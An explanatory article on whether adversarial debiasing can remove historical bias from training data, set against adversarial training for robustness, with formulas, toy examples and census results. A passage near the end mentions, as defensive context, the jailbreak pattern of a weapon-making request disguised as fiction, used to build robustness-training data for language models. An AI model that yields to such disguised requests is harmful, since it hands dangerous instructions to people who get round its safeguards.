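# Can adversarial training remove historical bias from training data, and how does it differ from adversarial training for robustness?

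## What historical bias is, and what it would mean to remove it

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay, while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict a protected attribute from the model's output or internal workings. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. Training penalizes the model whenever the adversary predicts the attribute accurately, so the model learns to reveal as little about the attribute as possible. Advocates often present the method as a way to remove historical bias, which is bias that past decisions or past social conditions introduce into data.

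The method shares its name with a better-known technique, adversarial training for robustness, in which engineers alter inputs to make a model fail, then train the model on them until it gives the right answer. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, treats robustness as the primary use of adversarial learning and fairness as a further one.

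### How a model learns from records

A bank that wants to predict repayment starts with records of its past borrowers. Each record holds some features, X, such as occupation, income and age, and a label, Y, recording whether the borrower repaid. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, uses this as the running example in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the records through the formula, measures how far the predictions, Ŷ, are from the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The bank then applies the finished formula to new applicants. The records are the only source of information in training, so the model learns patterns left by prejudice just as it learns any others.

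A neural network does this in stages. Its early part, the encoder, turns X into a list of numbers called the representation H, and a final part turns H into a prediction. Training shapes H to hold whatever information helps predict Y. If sex or race helps, H may hold information about it, even when neither is an input.

Deleting the column for the protected attribute, Z, leaves other features, known as proxies, from which a model can work out Z. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this remedy "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for that reason. *Fair Adversarial Networks* (Čevora, 2020) gives two examples of proxies, a postcode in a segregated city and a profession that has long been mostly male or mostly female. Both are too useful for most purposes to throw away. The ICO gives working hours as another example. If more women than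 men in a sector work part-time, a model that uses hours to recommend redundancies may end up selecting by sex.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a toy example. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A hidden quantity v follows a normal distribution centred on r, and two noisy measurements of it, u and w, each follow a normal distribution centred on v, all with variance 1. The label is 1 whenever w is above zero, and the model is given only r and u. Ordinary logistic regression learns roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ converts any number into a probability, so it uses r directly. Deleting r does not help much, because u averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other and so still contains information about r. Trained with an adversary, the model learned roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r cancels the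 shift in u, because u − r has the same distribution in both groups.

So the model needed the protected attribute to become independent of it. The labels in the toy case are correct by construction, and a short calculation gives positive rates of 50% in one group and about 76% in the other. The debiased model scores people as though those rates were equal. Whether that removes a bias or adds an error depends on what caused the gap.

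### Three ways the past enters the data

Suppose a firm's records show that it hired 40 of every 100 men who applied and 20 of every 100 women. These shares are the groups' base rates. Y* denotes the true outcome that an unbiased record would contain, which here is whether the applicant would have done the job well. At least three histories could have produced these figures.

In one of them, men and women were equally suitable, 40 in every 100, and managers turned away half of the suitable women. This is label bias, where Y differs from Y* more for one group than the other. It is common in hiring software. Čevora observes that companies almost never link a candidate's characteristics to later performance, and more often just check whether a manager hired the person. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give examples from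 other fields. Police data use arrests to stand in for crimes, but the same conduct leads to more arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Medical data record diagnoses, but when the main symptom is self-reported pain, doctors more often miss the condition in women. By their account, purely random errors average out with enough data, but errors that differ by group remain.

In another scenario, the managers judged every applicant correctly, but fewer women were suitable because the training colleges had long refused to admit them. Here Y equals Y* for everyone, and the unfairness comes from the colleges' earlier decisions. Suresh and Guttag reserve the term "historical bias" for this case, in which the data accurately record an unfair reality. For example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but Google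 changed its results to show more. Guidance for EU institutions from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) uses the same example and warns that a model's output can be biased even when its training data are accurate and complete. Shrishak uses the term more widely, to include biased labelling. The wider sense is needed here because people who promise to clean historical data seldom say which of the two they mean.

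Or the records may have included so few women that the 20% figure rests on a handful of cases. A model fits best the group it sees most. The ICO notes that a credit model may predict lower repayment for women even if the women in its data repaid more often than the men. Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't prevent this if the group makes up only 5% of the population, as Suresh and Guttag point out. These problems also occur together. If a firm trains its model on actual job performance instead of its managers' decisions, it gets a better label, but only for the people it hired, and the women it wrongly turned away drop out of the data.

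The remedies also differ, because collecting more data fixes a fault in the sampling but not one in the measurement. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. He collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve because the new records carry ratings from the same kind of human assessor.

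The hiring table cannot show which history is true. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the "construct space", the qualities we would like to base a decision on, from the "observed space", the things we can measure. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who calls a dataset fair or biased has to assume something about it. Two such assumptions both fit the figures of 40 and 20. One, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements match the qualities. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities for the task, so a gap in the records must be distortion.

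Even if we knew Y* fully, we would still have to decide whether to correct for unfairness in the world itself. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) takes up a distinction from Mitchell and colleagues between statistical bias, a gap between the data and the world as it is, and societal bias, a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. Label bias can be corrected towards the facts, but a record of an unfair world may already be accurate, and altering it makes it a worse description in the hope of better decisions. That hope can be a good reason to alter the record, but it depends on a view of justice, which no algorithm can extract from the data.

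### Three definitions of a fair prediction

Most work on debiasing measures success by one of three statistical definitions. They are written here for a yes-or-no prediction and two groups.

**Demographic parity** requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)

A bank meets it by approving the same share of men and of women.

**Equalised odds** requires independence among people with the same recorded label:

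P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who repay, the bank approves the same share of men and women, and likewise among people who default.

**Equal opportunity** keeps only the half of that condition that concerns the favourable label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 1)

Men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan, whatever happens to those who would not.

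Hardt and colleagues proposed the second and third criteria because they thought the first, demographic parity, was seriously flawed. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and at random among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups, while equalised odds always allows one.

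Demographic parity and equalised odds cannot in general hold together. In the hiring example, a model satisfies equalised odds if it selects the same share *a* of the people the firm hired, and the same share *b* of those the firm rejected, for both sexes. It then selects 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* of the men and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* of the women. Demographic parity requires these to be equal, which is possible only if *a* = *b*. The model would then select hired and rejected people at the same rate, so its selections would be unrelated to the firm's hiring decisions.

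The case for equalised odds, however, assumes that Y is the true outcome, as Hardt and colleagues define it. That is reasonable enough in their loan example. But if Y is a manager's decision, a model that copies every decision, biased or not, satisfies equalised odds perfectly. Someone who believes that the groups are equally able therefore has grounds to prefer demographic parity, which does not depend on Y. Choosing a definition thus involves a belief about the data, and *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that the common criteria differ considerably in how well they withstand errors in the labels.

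### The claim that adversarial methods clean the data

Čevora, of the London company illumr, makes the boldest version of the claim. In his system, one network reproduces each record as closely as it can, while an adversary tries to guess race, or another protected characteristic, from the reproduction. This produces an altered dataset that analysts can use with their usual tools. Čevora calls this "removing bias from data" and argues that it avoids the dispute over definitions of fairness, since fairness now means only that nobody can detect the attribute in the data. He reasons that an agent that does not know a person's race cannot discriminate by it. But if a table is independent of race, every decision computed from it alone satisfies demographic parity, so the analyst has adopted one of the disputed definitions without being told. Čevora reports that the adversary fell to the level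 of chance on five real datasets, and leaves the effect on actual decisions to another paper.

Academic authors use similar language. *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) says that fair representation learning, a family that includes adversarial methods, can "remove biases from data", and that its own algorithm can "transform unfair data into fair data". The paper's formal definition is much narrower. It requires zero mutual information between the representation H and the protected attribute Z, I(H; Z) = 0, which holds exactly when H provides no information about Z. The paper's algorithm is not adversarial. It uses an invertible transformation, which Cerrato and colleagues concede cannot remove the information about Z and only obscures the difference between groups.

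Practical guides present the benefit in terms of decisions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* describes a CV-screening model trained in this way as "ensuring hiring decisions cannot be influenced by protected characteristics even indirectly". But the guide's list of limitations includes that the method is not formally guaranteed to eliminate bias, particularly when other features reveal the attribute. This exception is awkward for the claim because such proxies are the reason for using an adversary.

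Zhang and colleagues were more careful than many who came after them. They write of "mitigating" bias and warn in a footnote that "debiasing" "may not be quite the right word", as some bias may remain. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists changing the learning process among the remedies for data that reflect past discrimination, but says that attempts to remove bias mathematically can be difficult and sometimes misguided. Shrishak holds that no automated mechanism can fully detect and mitigate bias. In *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, complains that EU policy documents treat a "debiased" dataset as a guarantee of fair systems despite such warnings.

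Much of this disagreement comes from running together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. *The data are corrected.* The recorded label Y now agrees with the true outcome Y*, or at least agrees more often than before.
2. *The attribute is gone from the representation.* No classifier, including one that played no part in the training, can guess Z from H better than chance.
3. *The decisions are fairer.* The predictions satisfy a stated definition of fairness, or fewer people lose a job or a loan that they should have had.

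In its usual form, adversarial training does not literally remove bias from the data. Shrishak classes adversarial debiasing as "in-processing", which changes how a model trains, and Zhang and colleagues leave every record unchanged. Other techniques do adjust the data. Relabelling switches the labels of borderline cases until both groups have the same share of positives. Reweighing makes some records count for more. If women with a positive label should make up 30% of a dataset but make up only 20%, each of them gets a weight of 1.5. Neither technique has access to Y*, though. Both adjust the records on the assumption that the base rates ought to match.

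If H is independent of Z, any decision computed from H alone satisfies demographic parity. It need not satisfy equalised odds, and it may still turn away the wrong people in both groups. Fair-looking decisions also don't prove that the representation is independent of Z. The toy model of Zhang and colleagues gave predictions independent of r even though r was one of its inputs, with a weight of −0.6.

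## How adversarial debiasing works and what it optimises

### Where the method came from

The idea of training one network to defeat another predates its use for fairness. Schmidhuber used it in 1991 to learn codes in which no element helps to predict another. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made it famous with generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

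The version that debiasing borrows appeared in the same year, for a problem unrelated to fairness. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted to train a classifier on labelled images of one kind, such as computer-generated ones, and have it work on another kind, such as photographs, for which they had no labels. They added a second classifier to predict the kind of image from the encoder's representation, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. Once both kinds of image produce similar representations, a label predictor trained on one kind has a good chance of working on the other.

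In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained the adversary to guess a person's sex or race instead of the kind of image. Their system has an encoder that turns the input X into a representation H, a predictor that guesses the outcome Y from H, an adversary that guesses the person's sex or race, Z, from H, and a decoder that reconstructs X from H. The training loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the prediction error and the adversary's success. The first two terms keep H useful, since an encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everybody the same H. On census income and hospital readmission data, the method gave better trade-offs between accuracy and equal selection rates than an earlier clustering method in most of the settings they tried.

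Later work tied the adversary to particular definitions of fairness. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that the definition a model approaches depends on whose data the adversary trains on. A sample balanced between the groups worked much better than a random one, and very small samples were enough. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) wrote separate adversarial objectives for demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. At about the same time, Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary from the representation to the model's output, which is the simplest version to follow step by step.

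### One training step

In the bank example, the predictor, with weights W, takes a batch of past borrowers and outputs each one's probability of repaying, Ŷ. Its loss, L_P, measures how far these probabilities are from the recorded labels Y. The adversary, with weights U, predicts each borrower's sex from Ŷ, and its loss, L_A, measures how far these predictions are from the recorded Z. Zhang and colleagues leave the exact form of the losses open. For yes-or-no variables, Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the right answer. A confident wrong prediction therefore produces a large loss.

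Both networks then adjust their weights. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight rises, so a network lowers its loss by moving its weights against the gradient. The adversary does exactly this with ∇_U L_A. The predictor moves W against a combination of three terms:

∇_W L_P − proj(∇_W L_P onto ∇_W L_A) − α ∇_W L_A

The first term is ordinary training, which fits the predictions to the labels. The last term has a minus sign, so it pushes W in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, and the engineer sets its strength with α. This method works only because Ŷ is a probability. If Ŷ were a hard yes or no, a tiny change in W would not change it, and the adversary's loss would have no useful slope.

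The middle term deals with a conflict between the other two. Suppose the predictor has two weights, ∇_W L_P is (2, 3), ∇_W L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the middle term, the combination is (2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3), and moving against it lowers both weights. But lowering the first weight also lowers the adversary's loss, which training is meant to raise. The projection is the part of (2, 3) that lies along (1, 0), which is (2, 0). Subtracting it as well gives (−1, 3). The first weight now goes up, which raises the adversary's loss, while the second still goes down, which improves the predictions.

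For a small step, whatever the two gradients are, the projection removes the part of the prediction step that would change the adversary's loss, so α alone sets how fast that loss rises. The projection reduces accuracy, and if the same information predicts repayment and reveals sex, it cancels most of the learning.

α must be large enough to stop the predictor from revealing the attribute, but if it is too large, the predictor can do well by guessing at random, since random guesses reveal nothing about a person's sex. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* that a high α can produce erratic predictions that only serve to increase the adversary's loss. They choose α by checking error and bias on held-out labelled data. Zhang and colleagues raised α in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and shrank the predictor's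 step size faster than α grew.

The two networks also have to improve at a similar pace. Edwards and Storkey note that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%.

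### How the adversary's inputs select the definition of fairness

The update rule is the same for every definition of fairness. What changes is the information the adversary receives.

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predicted probability Ŷ. If it can predict sex (Z) from Ŷ, the two are dependent, and training pushes the predictor to remove that dependence.

For equalised odds, the adversary receives both the prediction Ŷ and the recorded label Y, so it can use Y alone to help predict sex. In the test data that Zhang and colleagues used, women are 15% of the people with high incomes and 39% of the rest, so income already gives some information about sex. The predictor is penalised only when Ŷ helps the adversary predict sex better than it could from Y alone. The two groups may therefore keep different selection rates, as long as the difference comes from the labels.

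For equal opportunity, the adversary receives Ŷ and trains only on data from people with the favourable label. Zhang and colleagues credit this technique to Beutel and colleagues.

The 2018 paper's verbal definition of equalised odds mistakenly requires Ŷ and Z to be independent given Ŷ. Every predictor meets that condition, because Ŷ cannot vary with Z once Ŷ is fixed. The definition should condition on Y, as the formula beneath it and the proofs do.

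### Three places for the adversary

An adversary that reads only the model's predictions, Ŷ, constrains only those predictions. Madras and colleagues show that, with their proposed objective and an optimal adversary, this training amounts to adding the gap in selection rates or error rates directly to the loss, which an engineer could do without a second network. The model's internal representation may still encode the sensitive attribute, and anyone who reuses that representation for another purpose gets no protection.

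**On the representation.** Here the adversary reads H, and the usual tool is Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal. Write θ_H, θ_Y and θ_Z for the weights of the encoder, the predictor and the adversary, and L_Y and L_Z for the losses on the label and on the protected attribute. The objective is

E(θ_H, θ_Y, θ_Z) = L_Y(θ_H, θ_Y) − λ L_Z(θ_H, θ_Z)

The encoder and the predictor minimise E while the adversary maximises it, which for the adversary means minimising L_Z. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its own weights. Ganin and Lempitsky reach for it with a layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward the layer passes H along unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so that the encoder's update becomes

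θ_H ← θ_H − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ_H − λ ∂L_Z/∂θ_H)

where μ is the step size. Ordinary training software can then run the whole contest as a single job. This is the rule of Zhang and colleagues without the projection, with λ doing the work of α, so an encoder's step can still help the adversary when the prediction task pulls hard enough that way.

An adversary that reads H is stronger than one that reads Ŷ, because the predictor computes Ŷ from H. Madras and colleagues turn this into a bound. An adversary's score is the sum of the shares of each group that it identifies correctly, minus 1, so blind guessing scores 0. If a lending model trained on H approves 70% of men and 50% of women, an adversary could copy that model and guess "man" for everyone it approves and "woman" for everyone it rejects. It would be right about 70% of the men and 50% of the women and would score 0.2, which equals the gap in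 approval rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high, so if its score is close to 0, no decision rule that reads only H can approve the two groups at very different rates, even if the rule's designer wants to discriminate.

Madras and colleagues tested this on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten medical conditions that were not used to train the encoder. Their encoder gave the smallest equalised-odds gap on seven of the ten conditions. On average, an encoder trained against an output-only adversary did no better than one trained with a plain fairness penalty, as the theory predicts.

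However, the bound holds for the best possible adversary, and the one that training produces may be weaker. The guarantee in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) also requires an adversary that can represent every function the label predictor can. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that, in practice, new probes often recover the attribute from trained encoders.

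Most recent work puts the adversary here. *FairITR* (2026) does this for rules that choose a medical treatment for each patient. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses gradient reversal while pretraining a general model for tables. A random column serves as the protected attribute in each training task, and the finished model is meant to suppress whichever attribute its user names.

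Edwards and Storkey also tried a third arrangement, in which the adversary reads a reconstruction of the input. They took about 10,000 photographs of faces, printed text over half of them, and trained a network to reproduce each picture so that an adversary could not tell whether the original had contained text. The network learned to replace the letters with plausible skin and hair, even though it never saw the same picture with and without text.

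Čevora's Fair Adversarial Networks apply the same arrangement to tables of personal data. The rewriting network minimises the difference between the old table and the new one, plus a constant times the adversary's performance, plus some further terms that keep the output usable. Čevora points out a problem that affects all three placements: when the adversary fails, the attribute may be gone, or the adversary may not have caught up with the latest change to the encoding. Finding out requires training the adversary fully, which would take far too long after every update. His system therefore estimates how a fully trained adversary would perform, using a method his company keeps secret. To check the finished tables, he trained the adversary afresh from three random starting points, for 10,000 passes through the data each time, and kept the best result. That check used a network with one hidden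 layer, so it gives little evidence of what a larger one might find.

### What the proofs guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first is that, under certain assumptions, the adversary ends training with no advantage from seeing Ŷ. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's. It also assumes that the predictor converges to weights W* and the adversary to weights U*. Finally, it assumes that some predictor weights, W₀, give everyone the same output, and that some adversary weights, U₀, ignore Ŷ and are the best available when Ŷ is useless.

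The proof bounds the adversary's final loss above and below by the same value. The loss cannot be higher than it would be with U₀, because the adversary would otherwise still be moving towards U₀. It cannot be lower than it would be if the predictor switched to W₀, because the predictor would otherwise still be moving towards W₀. With W₀ the predictor's output is constant, so the adversary can do no better than it does with U₀, and the two bounds are equal.

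The second proposition derives demographic parity from this. It uses the entropy of Z, H(Z), which is the lowest average cross-entropy loss achievable by guessing Z without evidence. (H here means entropy, not the representation.) Women are a third of the test data in the experiment described below, so an adversary that always gives a one-in-three probability of "woman" has a loss of about 0.64. If Ŷ carried any information about sex, an optimal adversary would use it to get below 0.64. So if an optimal adversary's loss is still H(Z), Ŷ must be independent of Z. The third proposition repeats the argument with Y known to both sides. The lowest loss achievable without Ŷ is then H(Z | Y), about 0.61 in the same data, and the result is equalised odds.

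These guarantees require an optimal adversary, convergence and the bowl-and-dome shape, and Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet their assumptions. If the adversary can fit only straight lines, the same reasoning shows only that Ŷ has no linear relationship with Z, and a curved one may remain. None of the propositions guarantees accuracy, since a model that gives everyone the same score satisfies all three conclusions. Zhang and colleagues expect the predictor to still do well at its task, and they support this with experiments.

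Newer papers qualify their results in the same way. The result in *FairITR* holds at the global optimum of the contest. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), on recommender systems, derives conditional independence for an adversary that sees the label, but notes that the equilibrium is local because neural network training can settle at many points. Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy". *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a demographic-parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points for that method on census data.

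### Why the toy model penalises one group

In the previous section's toy example, the model sees a person's group r and a noisy measurement u of a hidden quantity. The example has an exact solution, so we can see what the model lost by being trained against the adversary.

The best estimate of the hidden quantity is (u + r)/2, halfway between u and the group's average, r. Calculating the chance of a positive label from this estimate gives almost exactly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), the formula that ordinary logistic regression found. So the plain model uses r because, of two people with the same u, the one in group 1 is more likely to have a positive label.

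Demographic parity requires that predictions not reflect that at all, so the debiased formula, σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), gives r a negative weight. For two people with u = 1, one from each group, the true chances of a positive label are about 66% in group 0 and 79% in group 1. The plain model predicts 67% and 80%, while the debiased model predicts 77% and 65%, reversing their order.

The debiased scores average about 62% in both groups, against actual rates of 50% in group 0 and 76% in group 1. However, if a decision-maker accepts everyone who scores above one half, the plain model produces a much wider gap than the labels contain, accepting 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1. The debiased model accepts 76% of each.

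### The census experiment

The main test in the 2018 paper uses the UCI Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census and records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The predictor was a logistic regression, the protected attribute was sex, and the target was equalised odds, so the adversary received the true income bracket as well as the prediction. The first attempts often settled closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, and raising α over time helped correct this. The paper reports the full counts for the 16,281 people in the test set, which show where the results changed.

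| | Women, plain model | Women, debiased | Men, plain model | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted high, income high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| Predicted high, income low | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Predicted low, income high | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Predicted low, income low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| Share predicted high | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The method worked by its own standard. Among people with low incomes, the plain model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5% of women and 9.2% of men, and debiasing changed these rates to 6.5% and 7.0%. Among people with high incomes, the plain model missed 45% of women and 37% of men, and the debiased model missed 45% and 43%. Neither remaining difference between women and men is statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which Zhang and colleagues call a small effect.

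The model came to identify high-earning women and men at equal rates because, after debiasing, it missed 222 more of the men. It found almost the same number of high-earning women, 327 of 590 compared with 325 before. It also predicted a high income for 195 more women, but 193 of them had low incomes, so the share of correct predictions among women predicted to have high incomes fell from 73% to 51%.

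Equalised odds permits this because it requires only that error rates be equal, whether they become equal by improving or by getting worse. If a lender used the predictions to grant credit, more women would get loans, and nearly all of the additional loans would go to women with low incomes. Somebody might want that outcome as a matter of policy, but it would not mean that the model had found deserving women whom the plain model overlooked.

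### What the objective leaves out

All the versions above optimise some combination of the error in predicting Y, the adversary's error in predicting Z, and sometimes the error in rebuilding X. None of these errors is measured against Y*, the true outcome.

The hiring figures of the firm described earlier fitted both biased managers and accurate ones. If the applicants' features are also the same in both cases, the tables of X, Y and Z are identical, and the algorithm, started from the same random numbers, produces the same model from each. Since it does the same thing when the managers made no mistakes, it cannot be correcting the biased managers' mistakes. Training with an equalised-odds adversary uses the biased labels twice, as the target of the predictions and as the standard for judging whether those predictions are fair.

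The 193 additional women in the census counts are errors because the label, income, is a fact. If the label had been a manager's hiring decision, some of the 193 might have been good candidates whom the manager had wrongly rejected, and the fall in accuracy might have been an improvement. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, make this point about their own CV-scoring model, which they trained with gradient reversal on scores that the dataset's makers had deliberately biased by gender. They note that the model's error therefore measures how closely it matches the biased labels, not whether its scores are correct. They could compare its rankings with unbiased scores only because the 24,000 CVs were synthetic.

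The adversary's half of the objective also does not depend on why the data reveals group membership. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), which applies gradient reversal to diagnosis, notes that the adversarial term penalises all information about the sensitive group, whether it is a misleading shortcut or a legitimate clinical sign.

Sanford and colleagues use adversarial debiasing in a case where the true values are known. They estimate forest cover in West Africa from satellite images, and they worry that the errors differ near roads, which would distort any study of how roads affect forests. Their adversary is trained to predict from the model's errors whether a place is near a road. They can compute these errors because researchers had labelled the real forest cover at 20,621 points by examining high-resolution imagery. An employer can't compute the same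 kind of error for applicants it rejected, because it doesn't know how they would have done the job.

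## How this differs from adversarial training for robustness

### Adversarial examples

Robustness training exists because a classifier that does well on ordinary data can fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered very slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can store, and a well-known image classifier gave it a different label.

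"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses linear models to explain why small changes to an input can change a model's answer. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two features, and accepts everyone who scores above zero. An attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, a limit usually written ε. The attacker lowers the score most by lowering x₁ by 0.1 and raising x₂ by 0.1, which reduces it by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. In general, the largest possible change is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features and the same average absolute weight of 1.5, the attacker can move the score by up to 150. An image has thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can together change the model's answer.

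Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones. They then trained a larger network on a mixture of original and altered digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that all shift the model's output in the same direction.

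### The robustness objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack and the defence as one problem:

min_W E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(W, x + δ, y) ]

W is the model's weights, L is its loss on the recorded label y, and E is the average over the data. The attacker adds a change δ to the input x, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that move no feature by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low under that attack.

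Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the following step:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + μ · sign(∇_x L(W, x_t, y)) )

The gradient here measures how fast the loss changes with each input feature, whereas the debiasing update uses gradients with respect to the weights. Taking only the sign moves every feature by the same step size, μ, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection, Π, moves any feature that has passed the limit back to it.

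For example, an applicant who would repay has features (0.5, 0.8) and a score of 0.2, so the lender accepts. With a step size of 0.04, the first step of the attack changes the features to (0.46, 0.84) and lowers the score to 0.08. The second changes them to (0.42, 0.88) and lowers the score to −0.04, so the lender now rejects the applicant. A third full step would exceed the limit of 0.1, so the projection stops it at (0.4, 0.9), where the score is −0.1. Training then adjusts the weights to raise this altered applicant's score and repeats the attack against the new weights.

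The best digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way was right more than 89% of the time under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached similar losses, so they conjectured that a model that resists projected gradient descent will resist any other attack that relies on gradients.

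Developers of large language models use the term "adversarial training" for a looser form of the same idea. They collect prompts that people or other models wrote to elicit bad behaviour, such as a request for weapon-making instructions disguised as fiction, and train the model to respond well to them. These prompts need not be close to ordinary ones, so the limit ε has no direct counterpart. This is still a kind of robustness training, because the model has to behave correctly on hostile inputs.

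### The two methods compared

The two methods share a name because both train a model against an adversary and look for a point where neither the model nor the adversary can improve, but they differ in nearly everything else.

| | Robustness training | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | A search for the most harmful change to each input | A second network that trains alongside the model |
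| What it controls | The input, within a set limit | Its own weights; it cannot alter any record |
| What it maximises | The model's error on the recorded label | Its own success at guessing the protected attribute |
| What the model must do | Predict the label correctly despite the adversary | Predict the label while making the adversary fail |
| Data needed | Inputs, labels and a definition of the allowed changes | Inputs, labels and each person's protected attribute |
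| Property that results | Predictions that stay right when an input changes slightly | Predictions or representations independent of the attribute |
| How to test success | Accuracy under new and stronger attacks | The accuracy of a new probe, and gaps in selection or error rates |

In robustness training, the attacker tries to raise the model's loss and the model is trained to keep it low. Debiasing involves two losses, and the model is trained both to lower its own loss and to raise the adversary's. A model that gives everyone the same score completely defeats a debiasing adversary. An attacker cannot change that model's output either, but the model still gets many labels wrong, and the robustness objective does not reward constant output in itself.

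An engineer can check whether a loan decision is robust by altering that applicant's features. Independence from sex is a property of the model's decisions across a population, so the engineer cannot check it from a single decision.

Both methods treat the training labels as correct. Robustness training gives each altered input the label of the original, and Goodfellow and colleagues compare the procedure to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. If a manager wrongly rejected a woman, a model trained this way learns to reject her and every applicant whose features differ only slightly from hers.

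### Why robustness training leaves the gap between groups

Suppose that men average 0.5 more than women on the first feature in the lending example and the same on the second. Their average scores then differ by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. To prepare the model for an attack that can move any one score by 0.3, robustness training subtracts 0.3 from each person's margin (how far the score falls on the correct side of zero) before computing the loss. The deduction is the same for men and women, and the calculation doesn't use the protected attribute, so no term in the objective closes the gap of 1.0.

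Robustness training can reduce how far an attacker can move a score, currently 0.3, by shrinking the weights. Halving both weights lowers that distance to 0.15 and the gap to 0.5, but every score keeps its sign, so the lender accepts the same people as before. A debiasing adversary could use the gap to guess sex, so training against it would push the weight on the first feature towards zero. Weights of (0, −1) would remove the gap, but an attacker could still move scores by 0.1, enough to flip the decision for anyone close to the threshold.

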